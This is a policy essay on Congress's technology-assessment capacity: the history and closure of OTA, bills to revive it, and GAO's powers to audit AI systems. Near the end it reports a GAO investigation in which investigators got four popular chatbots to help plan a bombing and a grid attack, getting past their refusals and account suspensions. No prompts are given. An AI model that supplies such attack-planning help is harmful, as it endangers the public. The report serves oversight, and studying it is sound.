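The debate over taggants continued after OTA's study. ATF began another review of explosives in 1996 and, according to its *Progress Report*, revisited OTA's analysis as part of it. Later in that review, ATF still urged careful thought before requiring taggants in commercial high explosives, because most criminal bombers used other materials. According to the National Academies' *History of Taggant Research and Use*, manufacturers raised much the same objections as before. By contrast, Switzerland began requiring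 identification taggants in 1980, although people disagree about how much they have helped the police there.

I don't think this was a failure, because the technology was unfinished and OTA said so. But a committee that had hoped for an answer would still have faced its original choice, though with better information.

### Lie detectors

The polygraph is more like the benefits software, because officials use it to reach conclusions about individuals. It records breathing, sweating, and blood pressure or pulse while an examiner asks questions. No known bodily reaction is unique to lying, so the examiner compares the person's reactions to different questions and infers from the pattern whether they are truthful.

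Federal agencies conducted about 7,000 polygraph examinations in 1973 and about 23,000 in 1982. In March 1983 President Reagan authorised agencies to make employees take polygraph tests during leak investigations, with penalties for refusing. The Defense Department also planned to use polygraphs to screen people with access to highly classified information. The chair of the House Committee on Government Operations and the committee's senior Republican jointly asked OTA whether the science supported these plans.

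The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) nine months after the request. The panel included the president of a polygraph firm as well as David Raskin and David Lykken, two psychologists who had long disagreed about how well the tests worked. OTA assessed only validity, which it defined as how accurately the test detects truth and deception, and left privacy, ethics and constitutional rights to others.

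OTA declined to give the polygraph a single accuracy score. The machine hardly varied, but the questions, examiners and reasons for testing did, so a result from one use might be a poor guide to another. Six earlier reviews of the research had put average validity anywhere from 64 to 98 percent. In the 24 studies OTA found that met its minimum scientific standards, the test correctly identified from about 35 to 100 percent of guilty people. OTA concluded that the polygraph did better than chance in investigations of specific crimes, but with error rates that could be considered significant.

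OTA found only four studies relevant to screening, the use that the administration most wanted to expand. All had serious flaws, and none examined the kind of screening that the government was proposing. The intelligence agencies had a survey in which the polygraph ranked as their most productive method of background investigation. OTA replied that the survey measured usefulness, not validity. Someone who believes in the machine may confess before the test starts, which helps the examiner but does not show that the test can detect a lie. The benefits department could make a similar mistake if it cited the money its software had saved as proof that the software was accurate.

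OTA also explained why screening is harder than investigating a crime. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is guilty and the test is right 99 percent of the time. It will probably catch the guilty person, but it will also flag about 10 of the 999 innocent ones, so only about 9 percent of the people it flags will be guilty. If the test were right 90 percent of the time, it would flag about 100 innocent people, and fewer than 1 percent of those flagged would be guilty. Police who test a suspect after an investigation have better odds because they already have some reason to suspect that person.

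By then Congress had imposed a moratorium, due to run until April 1984, on the Defense Department's expansion of polygraph testing. It did so before OTA published its findings, so the moratorium can't have been a response to them. The moratorium gave members time to get the evidence before the new policy took hold, much as a legislature might suspend a benefits system while someone tested it.

In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stopped most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff and job applicants. One of its exceptions covered employees whom a company reasonably suspected while investigating a specific loss. The law roughly followed OTA's earlier distinction between screening people and investigating particular incidents. Congress had its own review of the science to draw on when it restricted this technology for judging people.

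The case is weaker than it first looks, though. OTA had studied federal polygraph testing, but the 1988 act restricted companies and exempted government employers, including the agencies that had prompted the inquiry. The Congressional Research Service (2007) found the Energy Department still using polygraph screening more than two decades later, although under a new policy that the department expected to reduce the number of tests. Whether to continue the programme was still a question for Congress. It is also hard to say how much OTA contributed to the act, since members had objections about privacy and fairness, which OTA had deliberately set aside.

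### Slowness and duplication

Both friends and opponents of OTA complained that it was slow. Press reports put a typical study at 18 months to two years. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, granted that a late report may have some intellectual value, but said that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision.

Defenders replied that the staff testified, briefed committees and circulated working papers while a study was under way. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, argued in 2006 that many of OTA's reports were still useful. That is a good defence of their quality but a weaker answer to the charge that they came too late. The polygraph review suggests that OTA could work faster when it had a narrow question and existing research to review. A legislature can also plan for a slow study if it knows when a permission will expire,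 but it has more trouble when a scandal breaks and it must vote within weeks.

The second complaint was duplication. Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of OTA's budget, said in 1979 that colleagues kept telling him the office repeated work by GAO, CRS and the executive agencies. He had also heard that most of its studies were gathering dust in a warehouse. But a year earlier, a House subcommittee had found that OTA did essential work that no other legislative body could duplicate. Senator Daniel Inouye made a similar argument in 1995, describing GAO as an organisation of auditors and accountants and CRS as too busy answering members' requests.

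Both sides probably had a point. Several bodies could write about a technology, and some did. But if GAO had no engineers who could plan a test of taggants, its reports on explosives would not have made it a substitute for OTA. The duplication argument became much stronger once GAO had its own technology assessment team.

### Missile defence and the charge of bias

The charge of bias was more damaging. The journalist Donald Lambro claimed in his 1980 book *Fat City* that OTA's studies concentrated on Senator Edward Kennedy's concerns and reflected his opinions. The fiercest dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote a background paper for OTA on using directed-energy weapons in space to defend against missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative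 think tank, responded in 1984 by accusing at least one OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of objective analysis.

According to Heritage, experts from the missile defence programme and from Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's technical accuracy. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three analysts to review it. They praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage answered that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Four years later Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that OTA had long since lost any claim to be an objective scientific group. Holt has since defended OTA, arguing that it could see the technology would not work as claimed and said so.

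If Holt is right, OTA was punished for doing its job, but a senator in 1984 had no good way to find out. The critics from the missile defence programme had an obvious interest in its survival, and OTA's director, whose office was under attack, had chosen the reviewers. OTA might have been in a stronger position if supporters of the programme had helped choose the reviewers before anyone knew what the paper would conclude. The taggants panel had included explosives makers from the start. The makers still disputed some of the findings, but they would have found it harder to claim that nobody had heard them.

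Heritage's paper criticized OTA but also praised it for giving Congress analysis that did not come from industry, lobbyists or the executive, and judged its quality controls to be about as careful as those of GAO and CBO. Its main concern was work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Peha attributes part of the problem to one party's dominance of Congress for most of OTA's life, which meant the other party was always likely to suspect the office of serving the majority, even though the two parties had equal numbers on the board.

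### Values inside the analysis

Richard Sclove, who wrote a 2010 report on technology assessment for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argued that OTA sometimes encouraged the mistaken belief that policy analysis can be objective. Someone has to decide which effects of a technology to study and what counts as a good result, and those decisions involve values even if every figure in the report is correct.

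The two case studies partly support him. OTA confined its polygraph review to validity, which left out the objection that a lie detector might be an indignity even if it worked perfectly. In the taggants report, OTA said that costs were likely to be "reasonable" under some regulations and not under others, but no experiment can establish what is reasonable. An evaluator of the benefits software would make a similar choice by counting a wrongly refused claim and a wrongly paid one as equal errors.

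Sclove's criticism is better treated as a reason for evaluators to declare their choices, as OTA did when it listed the questions that the polygraph review would not address. It doesn't show that the results are just opinions, because whether the chips react with gunpowder does not depend on anyone's politics. Representative Sean Casten, who supported bringing OTA back, made this point when he said that members shouldn't start by arguing about the laws of thermodynamics.

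Sclove also wanted ordinary citizens to take part, and thought OTA had never learned how to draw on their views. One former employee called the charge that it lacked citizen participation "outrageous". Fred Wood, who had directed the polygraph project, was more willing to concede the point. He said representatives of organised groups took part in OTA's studies on principle, but that this took time and could still leave out some of the people affected. Those left out might well include benefit claimants. Including them would probably improve a study but slow it down, so a legislature could not fully satisfy both Sclove and Walker.

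### The closure in 1995

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and set out to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that wrote Congress's budget, described closing OTA as "legislative rightsizing" and said that GAO and CRS could take over any functions that proved essential. He called OTA's staff good, solid professionals who had done a good job, but he thought the office had strayed beyond science and outgrown its usefulness.

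Some Republicans tried to save OTA's work. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its money and analysts to CRS. Henry Hyde supported him, pointing out that this would cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million and remove 50 of 190 jobs without losing the function. According to the Senate appropriations committee, the House adopted an amendment to transfer OTA's functions to CRS. The committee opposed the transfer, arguing that the two bodies had very different purposes and methods and that a merger would substantially harm CRS. That argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that OTA and CRS had been doing the same work.

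The transfer never became law. President Clinton vetoed the first version of the spending bill, saying that Congress should not take care of its own business before the people's. In November he signed an identical bill, which gave OTA $3.6 million to wind up its affairs. The office had already closed on September 29, according to *OTA Reports, 1980* (2015), published by the online archive The Black Vault.

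People still disagree about why Congress closed the office. Packard said it duplicated work done elsewhere, but Congress could have addressed that by moving the staff to another agency, as Houghton suggested. The closure also saved very little by federal standards. It makes more sense as a gesture by a new majority that planned to cut other budgets and wanted to show that it had started with its own.

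Others think that Republicans closed OTA because they believed it was biased against them. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* called this belief the most significant reason they later opposed reviving it. The timing fits, since the missile defence dispute had left some conservatives with a grievance and they now had the votes to close the office. But this theory doesn't easily explain why Hyde, a prominent conservative, called for access to "an objective, scholarly source of information", or why Packard praised the staff.

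The political scientist Bruce Bimber offered a less obvious explanation in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). He saw OTA's neutrality as a strategy for survival. Experts who work for a president serve one person and benefit from helping that person win arguments. OTA served two chambers and two parties, any of which might turn against it, so it learned to avoid taking sides. This worked for about two decades, but it also meant that OTA rarely gave any faction anything essential. Many members thought well of the office, but few needed it enough to make saving it a priority when Congress made cuts.

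Bimber's account better explains why OTA's defence was weak than why OTA was attacked. Neutrality also can't fully explain the closure, because CBO and GAO try to be neutral too and both survived. One difference is that Congress routinely uses CBO's cost estimates, so members would notice within days if the estimates stopped, whereas no law required an OTA study before a vote.

OTA also depended on annual spending bills, so Congress could end its work by withholding a single year's funding, without finding anything wrong with the work. In the Congress that closed OTA, the House never formally appointed its half of the board, which left only the senators in place.

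## Attempts to restore a technology office in Congress

Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it in an annual spending bill and appointing a new board and advisory council. Members, including Rush Holt, have requested that funding several times since 1995, and others have tried to rewrite the statute first, but no attempt has yet produced a working office. Some reformers would rather expand the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

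Most of the proposals are better suited to what the benefits committee needed before the legislature let software decide claims than to what it needs now. At that time, the committee needed advice on what such systems can do, how other countries control them and what records the department should keep. Now that the permission is about to lapse, it needs evidence about one system, the caseworkers who might replace it and the cost of the change.

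### The six-million-dollar request

In 2019 the House's version of the 2020 spending bill for Congress included $6 million for OTA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the final act provided nothing. *Technology booms as congressional scrutiny withers* (2026) attributes the removal to the Senate. In *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano (CA-39)* (2024), Takano, a California Democrat who had led the effort, asked a House subcommittee for the same $6 million, with a fallback request in case Congress did not restore the office.

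That sum would fund a much smaller office than the old OTA. OTA's last full budget was about $33 million in 2019 prices, for some 190 jobs. At that rate, $6 million would have paid for about 35 jobs in 2019, and it would pay for fewer now. A restored office could start small and grow, as OTA did, but even OTA's first budget of $2 million was worth roughly $10 million in 2019 prices.

AI specialists may also cost more than most of OTA's staff did. Transformer notes that many of the people who understand AI best already work for companies whose salaries and equity Congress could not match. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying last year, the same amount Takano sought for the whole office.

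### The study that left out OTA

In 2018 Congress directed CRS to commission a study from the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a non-profit that advises on how government should work. Congress wanted to know whether it needed a separate entity to provide "nonpartisan advice on issues of science and technology", and whether that entity would duplicate existing services. NAPA's 2019 report recommended strengthening the science work of CRS and GAO, and creating an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor and a council to coordinate the various bodies.

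NAPA did not evaluate reviving OTA, although its report looks like a verdict against the idea and people who prefer GAO could easily cite it as one. According to the Congressional Research Service, NAPA left the option out because Congress had been building up technology assessment at GAO since 2002. That is a good reason to expect Congress to stay with GAO, but it isn't evidence that GAO would do the work better than a restored OTA.

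GAO had produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. It set up its dedicated science office, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA), in 2019 and planned that year to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. NAPA was therefore relying heavily on what GAO intended to build. Congress had asked about advice, so NAPA had little reason to consider who could test a system that an agency was already using.

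### Bills to rewrite the statute

Takano has also tried to change how OTA would work. In 2019 he and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, joined two senators, one from each party, in introducing a bill intended to make OTA "more accessible and responsive to Members' needs" (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2019). LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 51 Democrats and one Republican, Elise Stefanik of New York, as sponsors of the House version, which died in committee. LegiScan lists 32 Democrats and no Republicans for the 2022 version, which died in the same committee. Its entry for the 2023 version lists only 11 Democrats.

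Outside Congress, the idea had more support on the right than those numbers suggest. Schuman and Graves (2019), who wanted a modernised OTA, compiled a reading list that included an article from the conservative American Enterprise Institute and several papers from the free-market R Street Institute. *Bring in the nerds*, the proposal by Kevin Kosar and Zach Graves, was one of the R Street papers. Kosar and Graves also wrote an opinion piece, "Want to Shrink Government? Invest in Making Congress Smarter". Its title was plainly aimed at members who might otherwise see a new office as more bureaucracy, but few Republican members took up the argument.

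The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) sought to fix what its sponsors saw as flaws in the original office. The bill would have let any member, not only committee chairs, request a study, and required the office to explain its decision to the member as far as practicable. Staff could have given briefings and helped with draft legislation without waiting for the board, provided they relied on existing research and their own expertise. They could also have shared preliminary findings, which would have partly answered the complaint that OTA's reports arrived too late.

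The bill would also have changed who appointed the board's members. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate had appointed them. Under the bill, the majority and minority leaders would have jointly appointed the Senate's members, and the Speaker and minority leader would have jointly appointed the House's. Joint appointment would give the minority more say over who represents it. It might also make it easier to leave seats empty, as the House did in 1995, because either leader could refuse to agree.

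### The Congressional Office of Technology

On 29 October 2026 Takano, Foster and two other Democrats introduced a new version, H.R. 10946, with the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology. Obernolte's support matters because he is one of the Republicans most involved in writing AI law and co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act. Takano said when he introduced the bill that "Congress cannot continue flying blind into the future". Obernolte said the office would help members write evidence-based laws "without unnecessarily hindering innovation".

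According to MeriTalk, any member or committee could ask for technical assistance without the board's approval, and the office would have 14 calendar days to respond with analysis or guidance. Major assessments would need approval from the board, which would also set research priorities.

A nonpartisan technology office would meet an obvious need in Congress. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington policy group, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. The office could help those staff work out what the boss might want and whether draft legislation would achieve it. It would also give them an alternative to briefings from companies and advocacy groups.

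In the benefits case, a member might ask what the company means when it reports that few decisions turn out to be wrong. Within two weeks, an analyst could find that the company's report counts only refusals that claimants overturned on appeal, explain that this omits everyone who gave up without appealing, and suggest questions for the next hearing. That would be useful before the vote, but the member would still have no independent figure for the error rate, because nobody could obtain a fair sample of refusals and have experienced caseworkers decide them again in that time.

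Short requests could also take time away from longer work. If each of the 535 members of Congress sent one question a year to an office with 35 employees, all of them analysts, each analyst would have about 15 questions to answer. At a week per question, that would take nearly a third of the working year. One question per member is a low guess, since CRS handles tens of thousands of custom requests. With a legal deadline for the questions and none for the assessments, a busy director would probably put off the assessments.

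#### Balance between the parties

The bill tries to protect the office from accusations of partisanship. The board would have to balance, as far as practicable, the number of formal assessments done at each party's request. The director would report each year how many requests each party had made and how many the office had completed, and the board would publish the figures.

Balancing requests between the parties would help members outside the majority, who often have the most reason to question a system the majority introduced. But a count of requests is a crude measure, since a two-page survey and a two-year study might each count as one assessment. If one party asked for 20 assessments and the other for four, strict balance would limit the office to eight. This is presumably why the bill asks for balance only where practicable.

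Balanced requests would not have prevented OTA's worst dispute either. Supporters of missile defence objected to a paper's conclusion, and they would have done so whoever had requested the paper. The need for board approval could also be an obstacle in a case like that. If the new board were split equally between the parties, as the old one was, a party that had staked its reputation on the benefits software could withhold its votes and prevent the majority needed for a study. Members of both parties could still send in questions, but nobody would be testing the system.

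#### Experts on loan

The new bill would let the office appoint scientists and engineers from universities, companies and research institutes for up to a year. This might be the only way for a small public body to recruit people who have built large AI systems, since they would not have to give up their careers. The 2023 version allowed temporary appointments of people on leave from such institutions. According to MeriTalk, the new bill adds the one-year limit and calls for measures to prevent or mitigate conflicts of interest.

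Those measures would have to address several kinds of conflict of interest. An engineer on leave from the company that supplied the benefits software should not assess it. An engineer from a rival might be equally unsuitable, because the rival could win the contract if the legislature revoked the permission. Even someone from a company with no interest in benefits might hesitate to recommend a kind of test that their employer would dislike. Hammond makes a similar point about outside advice, saying that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also a commercial interest in the rules on selling chips.

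A year is also shorter than a typical formal assessment by OTA, which took 18 months to two years, so an engineer who joined at the start would leave before the end. Temporary experts would be more useful for answering members' questions or for designing a test that permanent staff could then carry out. The permanent staff would have to know enough to question the design after the expert who wrote it has returned to industry.

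#### Money and prospects

The bill would also require horizon scanning, which means looking for scientific and technological developments that may matter nationally before they become urgent. An office that noticed early that departments were replacing caseworkers with software could suggest that Congress attach an expiry date to each permission to do so. Horizon scanning helps Congress decide what to delegate and on what terms, but it would rarely reveal whether a particular system was failing.

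H.R. 10946 doesn't specify any funding. This isn't unusual, because Congress often sets up a body in one law and funds it in another, and the 2023 version had no funding clause either. But if Congress passed the bill and then left the office out of its spending bills, the only effect would be to rename an office that has no staff.

The earlier versions of the bill never advanced. The week after this one was introduced, FedScoop noted that about two months remained on the congressional calendar to pass it. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, so if it does not pass by then, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

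### Whether the office could test an AI system

None of the provisions that MeriTalk or FedScoop describes would lift the ban on OTA running its own test facilities or give the office access to AI developers' systems. The bill would amend the 1972 statute instead of replacing it, so the ban would remain unless the bill expressly removed it. The 2023 version amended the statute section by section, changing the rules on requests, the board, publication and temporary staff, but it kept the ban.

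The full title of the U.S. Congress's *Technology Assessment Act of 1972* describes the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as an aid in identifying and considering the "existing and probable impacts" of technology. Library research, interviews and expert panels may be enough for that purpose, since someone can study the impacts of automated benefit decisions, for example, without running the software.

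With enough money, the office could hire a university to test the benefits software, since the ban covers only facilities that the office itself operates. The university would need the software and real claims to test it on. If the department and the company refused to provide them, the board could use its old power to subpoena witnesses and documents, assuming the bill leaves that power in place. A subpoena might produce the company's internal error reports. Because a working model is not really a document, it is much less certain that a subpoena would also let an evaluator run the company's model.

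Based on the published descriptions, the new office would mostly advise members on laws. It could also support a decision to revoke by helping members interpret evidence that someone else had already collected. To collect that evidence itself, the office would need at least a clear statement that testing software does not count as running a test facility, and a right to use the systems that agencies buy. Both could be added to the bill in a few words, though companies would probably resist the second.

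### A science team in law and a science adviser

Two draft bills from 2026 follow NAPA's advice more closely. Both come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which wants Congress to have better technical help when it legislates on biology.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's existing science office, STAA, a permanent part of the agency by law. The Comptroller General would continue to run it and choose its director after consulting the relevant congressional committees. The commission also wants Congress to spend more on the office's horizon scanning, but asks only for "the funds necessary".

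The bill would mostly protect a team that already exists. It would make it harder for a future Comptroller General to merge STAA into another part of GAO or let it shrink, which is presumably possible now. Congress could still cut its budget, as OTA's history shows. The proposal does have an advantage over H.R. 10946, because STAA already has more than 100 people and would not have to spend its first years recruiting. Its staff also work in the same organisation as the auditors who examine federal agencies. If the benefits committee needed evidence soon, it would have better prospects with a team already at work.

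The same commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the adviser's office that NAPA recommended in 2019. The adviser would help members find out what CRS, GAO and others already know, and would direct each question to the right place. The office would do its own research only when a question fell outside the existing bodies' remits. This might be very helpful to new members who cannot tell which agency answers which kind of question, and the office would probably cost less than a full technology office.

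The proposed adviser would not do much for a member who wants to end a delegation. The adviser could send the benefits question to GAO, but that would not help if GAO lacked access to the software. The adviser's own position would also be weak. The draft has the adviser selected from six members of the CRS and GAO staff, and lets either chamber remove the adviser by resolution. That is a reasonable way to keep the adviser answerable to Congress, but a majority in one chamber could also use it against an adviser who kept reporting bad news about a programme the majority favoured. OTA's director had somewhat better protection, because the power to dismiss the director belonged to a board split equally between the parties.

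Neither draft had a sponsor in Congress when the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published it. The commission was still inviting members to lead or co-sponsor the drafts.

### A committee for AI

The Congress elected in November 2026 could also set up a committee devoted to AI, either in one chamber or jointly. This would cost much less than a new agency. Unlike analysts at OTA, CRS or GAO, members of a committee with subpoena power could call an AI company's engineers to testify, demand its records, and propose legislation as soon as they had enough evidence.

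But a committee's staff usually work for its chair or for the senior member of the minority, so the other side would give their findings less weight. The committee would also still need someone able to check technical claims, such as the company's engineers saying that the software wrongly refused only two insurance claims in a hundred. A committee on AI would therefore use independent evidence more than produce it. It might use it well, since it could ask for tests early and follow up on the results.

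### A separate office or a stronger GAO

One argument for a separate office, made in The New Republic, is that members hear from plenty of companies, lobbyists and advocates but lack the capacity to work out which of their claims are true. OTA was good at judging such claims, and in a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half of respondents called it "very" useful and none called it "not useful". In a 2023 letter quoted by the Office of Rep. Mark Takano (2023), members warned that gaps in their own expertise gave companies "an easy opportunity" to act as Congress's technical advisers.

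The magazine also describes a hearing in November 2001, after someone had sent anthrax spores through the post. Lawmakers there relied on a 1993 OTA report about weapons of mass destruction, even though the office had closed six years earlier. This is strong evidence that careful technical advice can remain useful for a long time, but it doesn't apply very well to tests of AI systems. The effects of anthrax had not changed since 1993, whereas a company might update its benefits software every few months. A test from last year could describe a product that no longer exists, so evidence for revocation requires someone who can repeat the test.

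The argument for building on GAO is that Congress has already paid for much of the capacity it needs. A separate office would have to recruit staff, establish a reputation and survive its first change of majority before anyone could depend on it. The sponsors of H.R. 10946 evidently take concerns about duplication seriously, since their bill would require the new office to coordinate with GAO and CRS. Supporters of a separate office generally accept that both agencies have improved since 1995 but argue that gaps remain.

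Supporters of a separate office have a fair point when it comes to writing laws. A member with a half-formed idea for a bill could get an answer within two weeks, without first persuading a committee chair that the question deserved a study. It matters less whether the experts work in a separate office or in GAO when the aim is to end a delegation. The benefits committee needs people who can examine the department's records, run the software and find out what happened to the caseworkers. GAO already examines such records as part of its ordinary work, while H.R. 10946, as reported, would not clearly entitle the new office to run the software.

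## The case for the audit office: the GAO

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) already does much of what a new technology office would have to learn. It works for Congress, has investigators and a legal right to see federal agencies' records, and checks whether agencies carry out its recommendations. If the benefits committee asked about the claims software, GAO could request the contract, the appeal figures and the number of remaining caseworkers, and the department would have to answer. Congress would not need to pass a law first or wait for a new office to find staff.

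In 1995 Senator Inouye could fairly object that GAO was an organisation of auditors and accountants. That objection is weaker now that GAO employs scientists and has begun to test AI models. It is less clear how much information GAO can get from private companies, and whether Congress will keep paying for this work.

### Who can start an audit

By law GAO must evaluate a federal programme when either chamber orders it or when a committee with jurisdiction asks. In practice GAO also takes requests from a committee's senior minority member. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can also begin an evaluation without a request.

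For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March audit of the government's guidance on AI and privacy, GAO questioned 12 experts over three days. It used their answers to identify ten problems that the president's budget office could reasonably address in its guidance. The guidance fully addressed two of them. The budget office did not comment on the draft audit.

This gives GAO an advantage over the Congressional Office of Technology proposed in H.R. 10946, where one party's board members might be able to block a study of the benefits software. Blocking a study at GAO would be harder, because a single senior member of the minority can request one and the Comptroller General can start one without a request.

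GAO also publishes the status of each recommendation it makes, and its officials bring the list to hearings. In testimony on AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), GAO counted 26 recommendations on managing information technology that the department had not yet carried out, and one more on updating its inventory of AI uses. As the count shows, an agency can leave a recommendation unaddressed for a long time, but a member who wants to press the department can use the list to raise specific items.

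### Records held by agencies

GAO's main power comes from section 716 of title 31 of the US Code. Each agency must give the Comptroller General the information he or she requires about its duties, activities, organisation and finances, and GAO may inspect the agency's records to get it. If an agency stalls, the Comptroller General can write to its head, citing the legal authority and the reason for the request. The head then has 20 days to describe anything withheld and explain why. After that, GAO can report the refusal to the president and Congress, and 20 days later it can sue.

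The statute bars a lawsuit in three situations. The first is when the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The second is when another statute specifically exempts the records from disclosure. The third is when the president or the budget director certifies that releasing certain internal deliberations or law-enforcement records could substantially impair the government's operations. Benefit claims do not obviously fit any of these, although a department might describe its internal arguments about the software as deliberations.

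GAO's power to sue for records has proved weaker than it looks. In 2001 two senior House Democrats asked GAO to find out whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met. Cheney refused to hand over the records, and David Walker, then Comptroller General, sued him. In *Walker v. Cheney* (2002) a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. The judge held that Walker lacked standing because he had suffered no personal injury and had not shown an injury to Congress as an institution. No committee had subpoenaed the records, and neither chamber had authorised the lawsuit. Walker did not appeal.

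Congress eventually responded with a 2017 law that confirms GAO's right to agency records and its authority to sue for them. That should help, but standing is a constitutional requirement, so a court could still dismiss GAO's suit. A Comptroller General acting at the request of a committee or a whole chamber would be in a much better position than one acting for the minority. The benefits committee should therefore be willing to issue its own subpoena rather than rely on GAO's access. But most departments do not want a public fight with the office that audits them every year, and GAO rarely needs to go to court.

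### Records held by companies

The department may not have what GAO needs. In the benefits case, the error records are on the company's servers, and GAO has much narrower rights against companies than against agencies.

Federal law gives GAO access to a contractor's records that relate directly to a contract if the government awarded the contract by negotiation rather than sealed bids. For commercial products, which the company also sells to other customers, the standard contract clause keeps a version of this right for purchases above a few hundred thousand dollars. But it covers only "directly pertinent" records, and the contractor need not create any record it would not otherwise keep. The right also generally does not extend to subcontractors that supply commercial products. If the benefits contractor had built its software on another company's language model, GAO could probably ask for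 the contractor's records but might have no right to the model developer's records.

The Supreme Court read "directly pertinent" narrowly in *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983). GAO wanted to see the drug company Merck's costs on fixed-price contracts for ordinary commercial medicines. The Court allowed access to the direct costs of making the drugs, but not to the costs of research, marketing and administration, except where Merck had charged them to the contracts. An AI company could make a similar argument about its model. Logs of decisions on the department's own claimants look directly pertinent, but tests the company ran on the model two years before it won the contract look more like research. Those tests may be what first showed the problem with mental illness claims.

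GAO has even less power over a developer with no federal contract. It can subpoena only those private records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see, so such a developer can decline to help.

The way agencies buy AI makes this worse. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an April audit of federal purchasing, examined 13 AI systems in depth. Most of their contracts were for services, often software that runs on the supplier's computers, in which case the agency has no copy to give an auditor. The Defense Department has also signed agreements with four leading AI companies, worth up to $200 million each, outside the usual purchasing rules. GAO has previously warned that such agreements could reduce accountability and transparency.

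GAO's access to an AI system depends largely on what the agency asked for when it signed the contract. The disaster agency FEMA bought software that assesses damage from aerial images, and later found that it could not share the results with state governments because it had not acquired the rights. A contract could also state that GAO may run the system, see its logs and receive notice of every update. These terms would cost little at the time of purchase, when several companies are competing for the work, and much more once the agency depends on one of them.

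### Scientists and a checklist

GAO's science office, STAA, has more than doubled in size since 2019 and still does the broad, forward-looking work that OTA did. In May 2026, GAO began a study of how AI has changed both cyberattacks and cyberdefence and which policies might help, according to *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, a database entry from EPTA, a European network of parliamentary technology offices.

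The team also works on ordinary audits. A director from STAA and one from GAO's contracting side signed the purchasing report together. This collaboration is an advantage of keeping the scientists in the audit office. An engineer in a separate technology office might know how to test the benefits software without knowing what the contract allows, and an accountant might have the opposite problem.

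In 2021 GAO published a framework for holding agencies accountable for AI. Its four parts cover governance, data, performance and monitoring, and each gives practices for agencies to follow, questions to ask and procedures for auditors. Under performance, an auditor would check whether the agency defined success and tested the system against that definition. Under monitoring, the auditor would check whether anyone looks for a decline in accuracy once the system is in use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported on how far the Department of Homeland Security had followed such practices in its use of AI for cybersecurity, and recommended that the department follow them fully.

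The framework gives the benefits committee a sensible set of questions, and the answers would quickly show whether the department had ever checked the company's figures. But the questions mainly cover what the department did. If it never tested the software, the auditors would report a gap in its controls, and the members would still not know how many claimants the software wrongly refuses.

### From interviews to covert tests

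In October 2024 GAO described how developers build generative AI, which produces text or images on request. It interviewed representatives of eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and read the companies' public documents. The companies described tests, safety policies and teams that look for weaknesses, but GAO said it "did not evaluate the efficacy of these practices". The companies also would not give details of their training data, so GAO could not judge whether they followed their own rules for selecting it.

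GAO had the same difficulty in a 2025 report on generative AI's effects on people and the environment. According to FedScoop's *GAO suggests policy reform to mitigate generative AI's human, environmental risks*, GAO found it hard to make definitive statements about risk because developers do not disclose some key technical information.

By spring 2026 GAO had found a way to get evidence without relying on the companies' cooperation. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, had asked how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO investigators opened accounts and tested the products as customers, without telling the developers.

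GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October report with the same main title as the privacy audit, describes the design. GAO used survey and web-traffic data to identify ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the four most used platforms as of April 2026. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid intended to do economic damage. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and referred to the platforms by letter so that readers could not tell which company's product had produced which result.

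All four platforms supplied information that could help someone plan an attack, each within 12 hours of testing. All four also blocked the investigators at some point, for example by refusing a request, removing material or suspending an account, but the investigators got past this each time. They then checked what they safely could through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions some errors: inaccurate maps and a proposed date on which the expected event was not taking place.

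GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November. GAO left out the prompts and methods, which was responsible, but it means that outsiders cannot repeat the tests and have to trust GAO's account.

### What the companies said about the tests

According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO accepted three limits of the tests after Anthropic, which makes Claude, raised them. The tests described the products at one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons among the platforms, which had not all faced the same scenario.

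Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured how far someone could have got with an ordinary search engine, so it could not show how much the AI had added. This is a serious gap, because if the same information was already easy to find, restricting the chatbots would prevent very little. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

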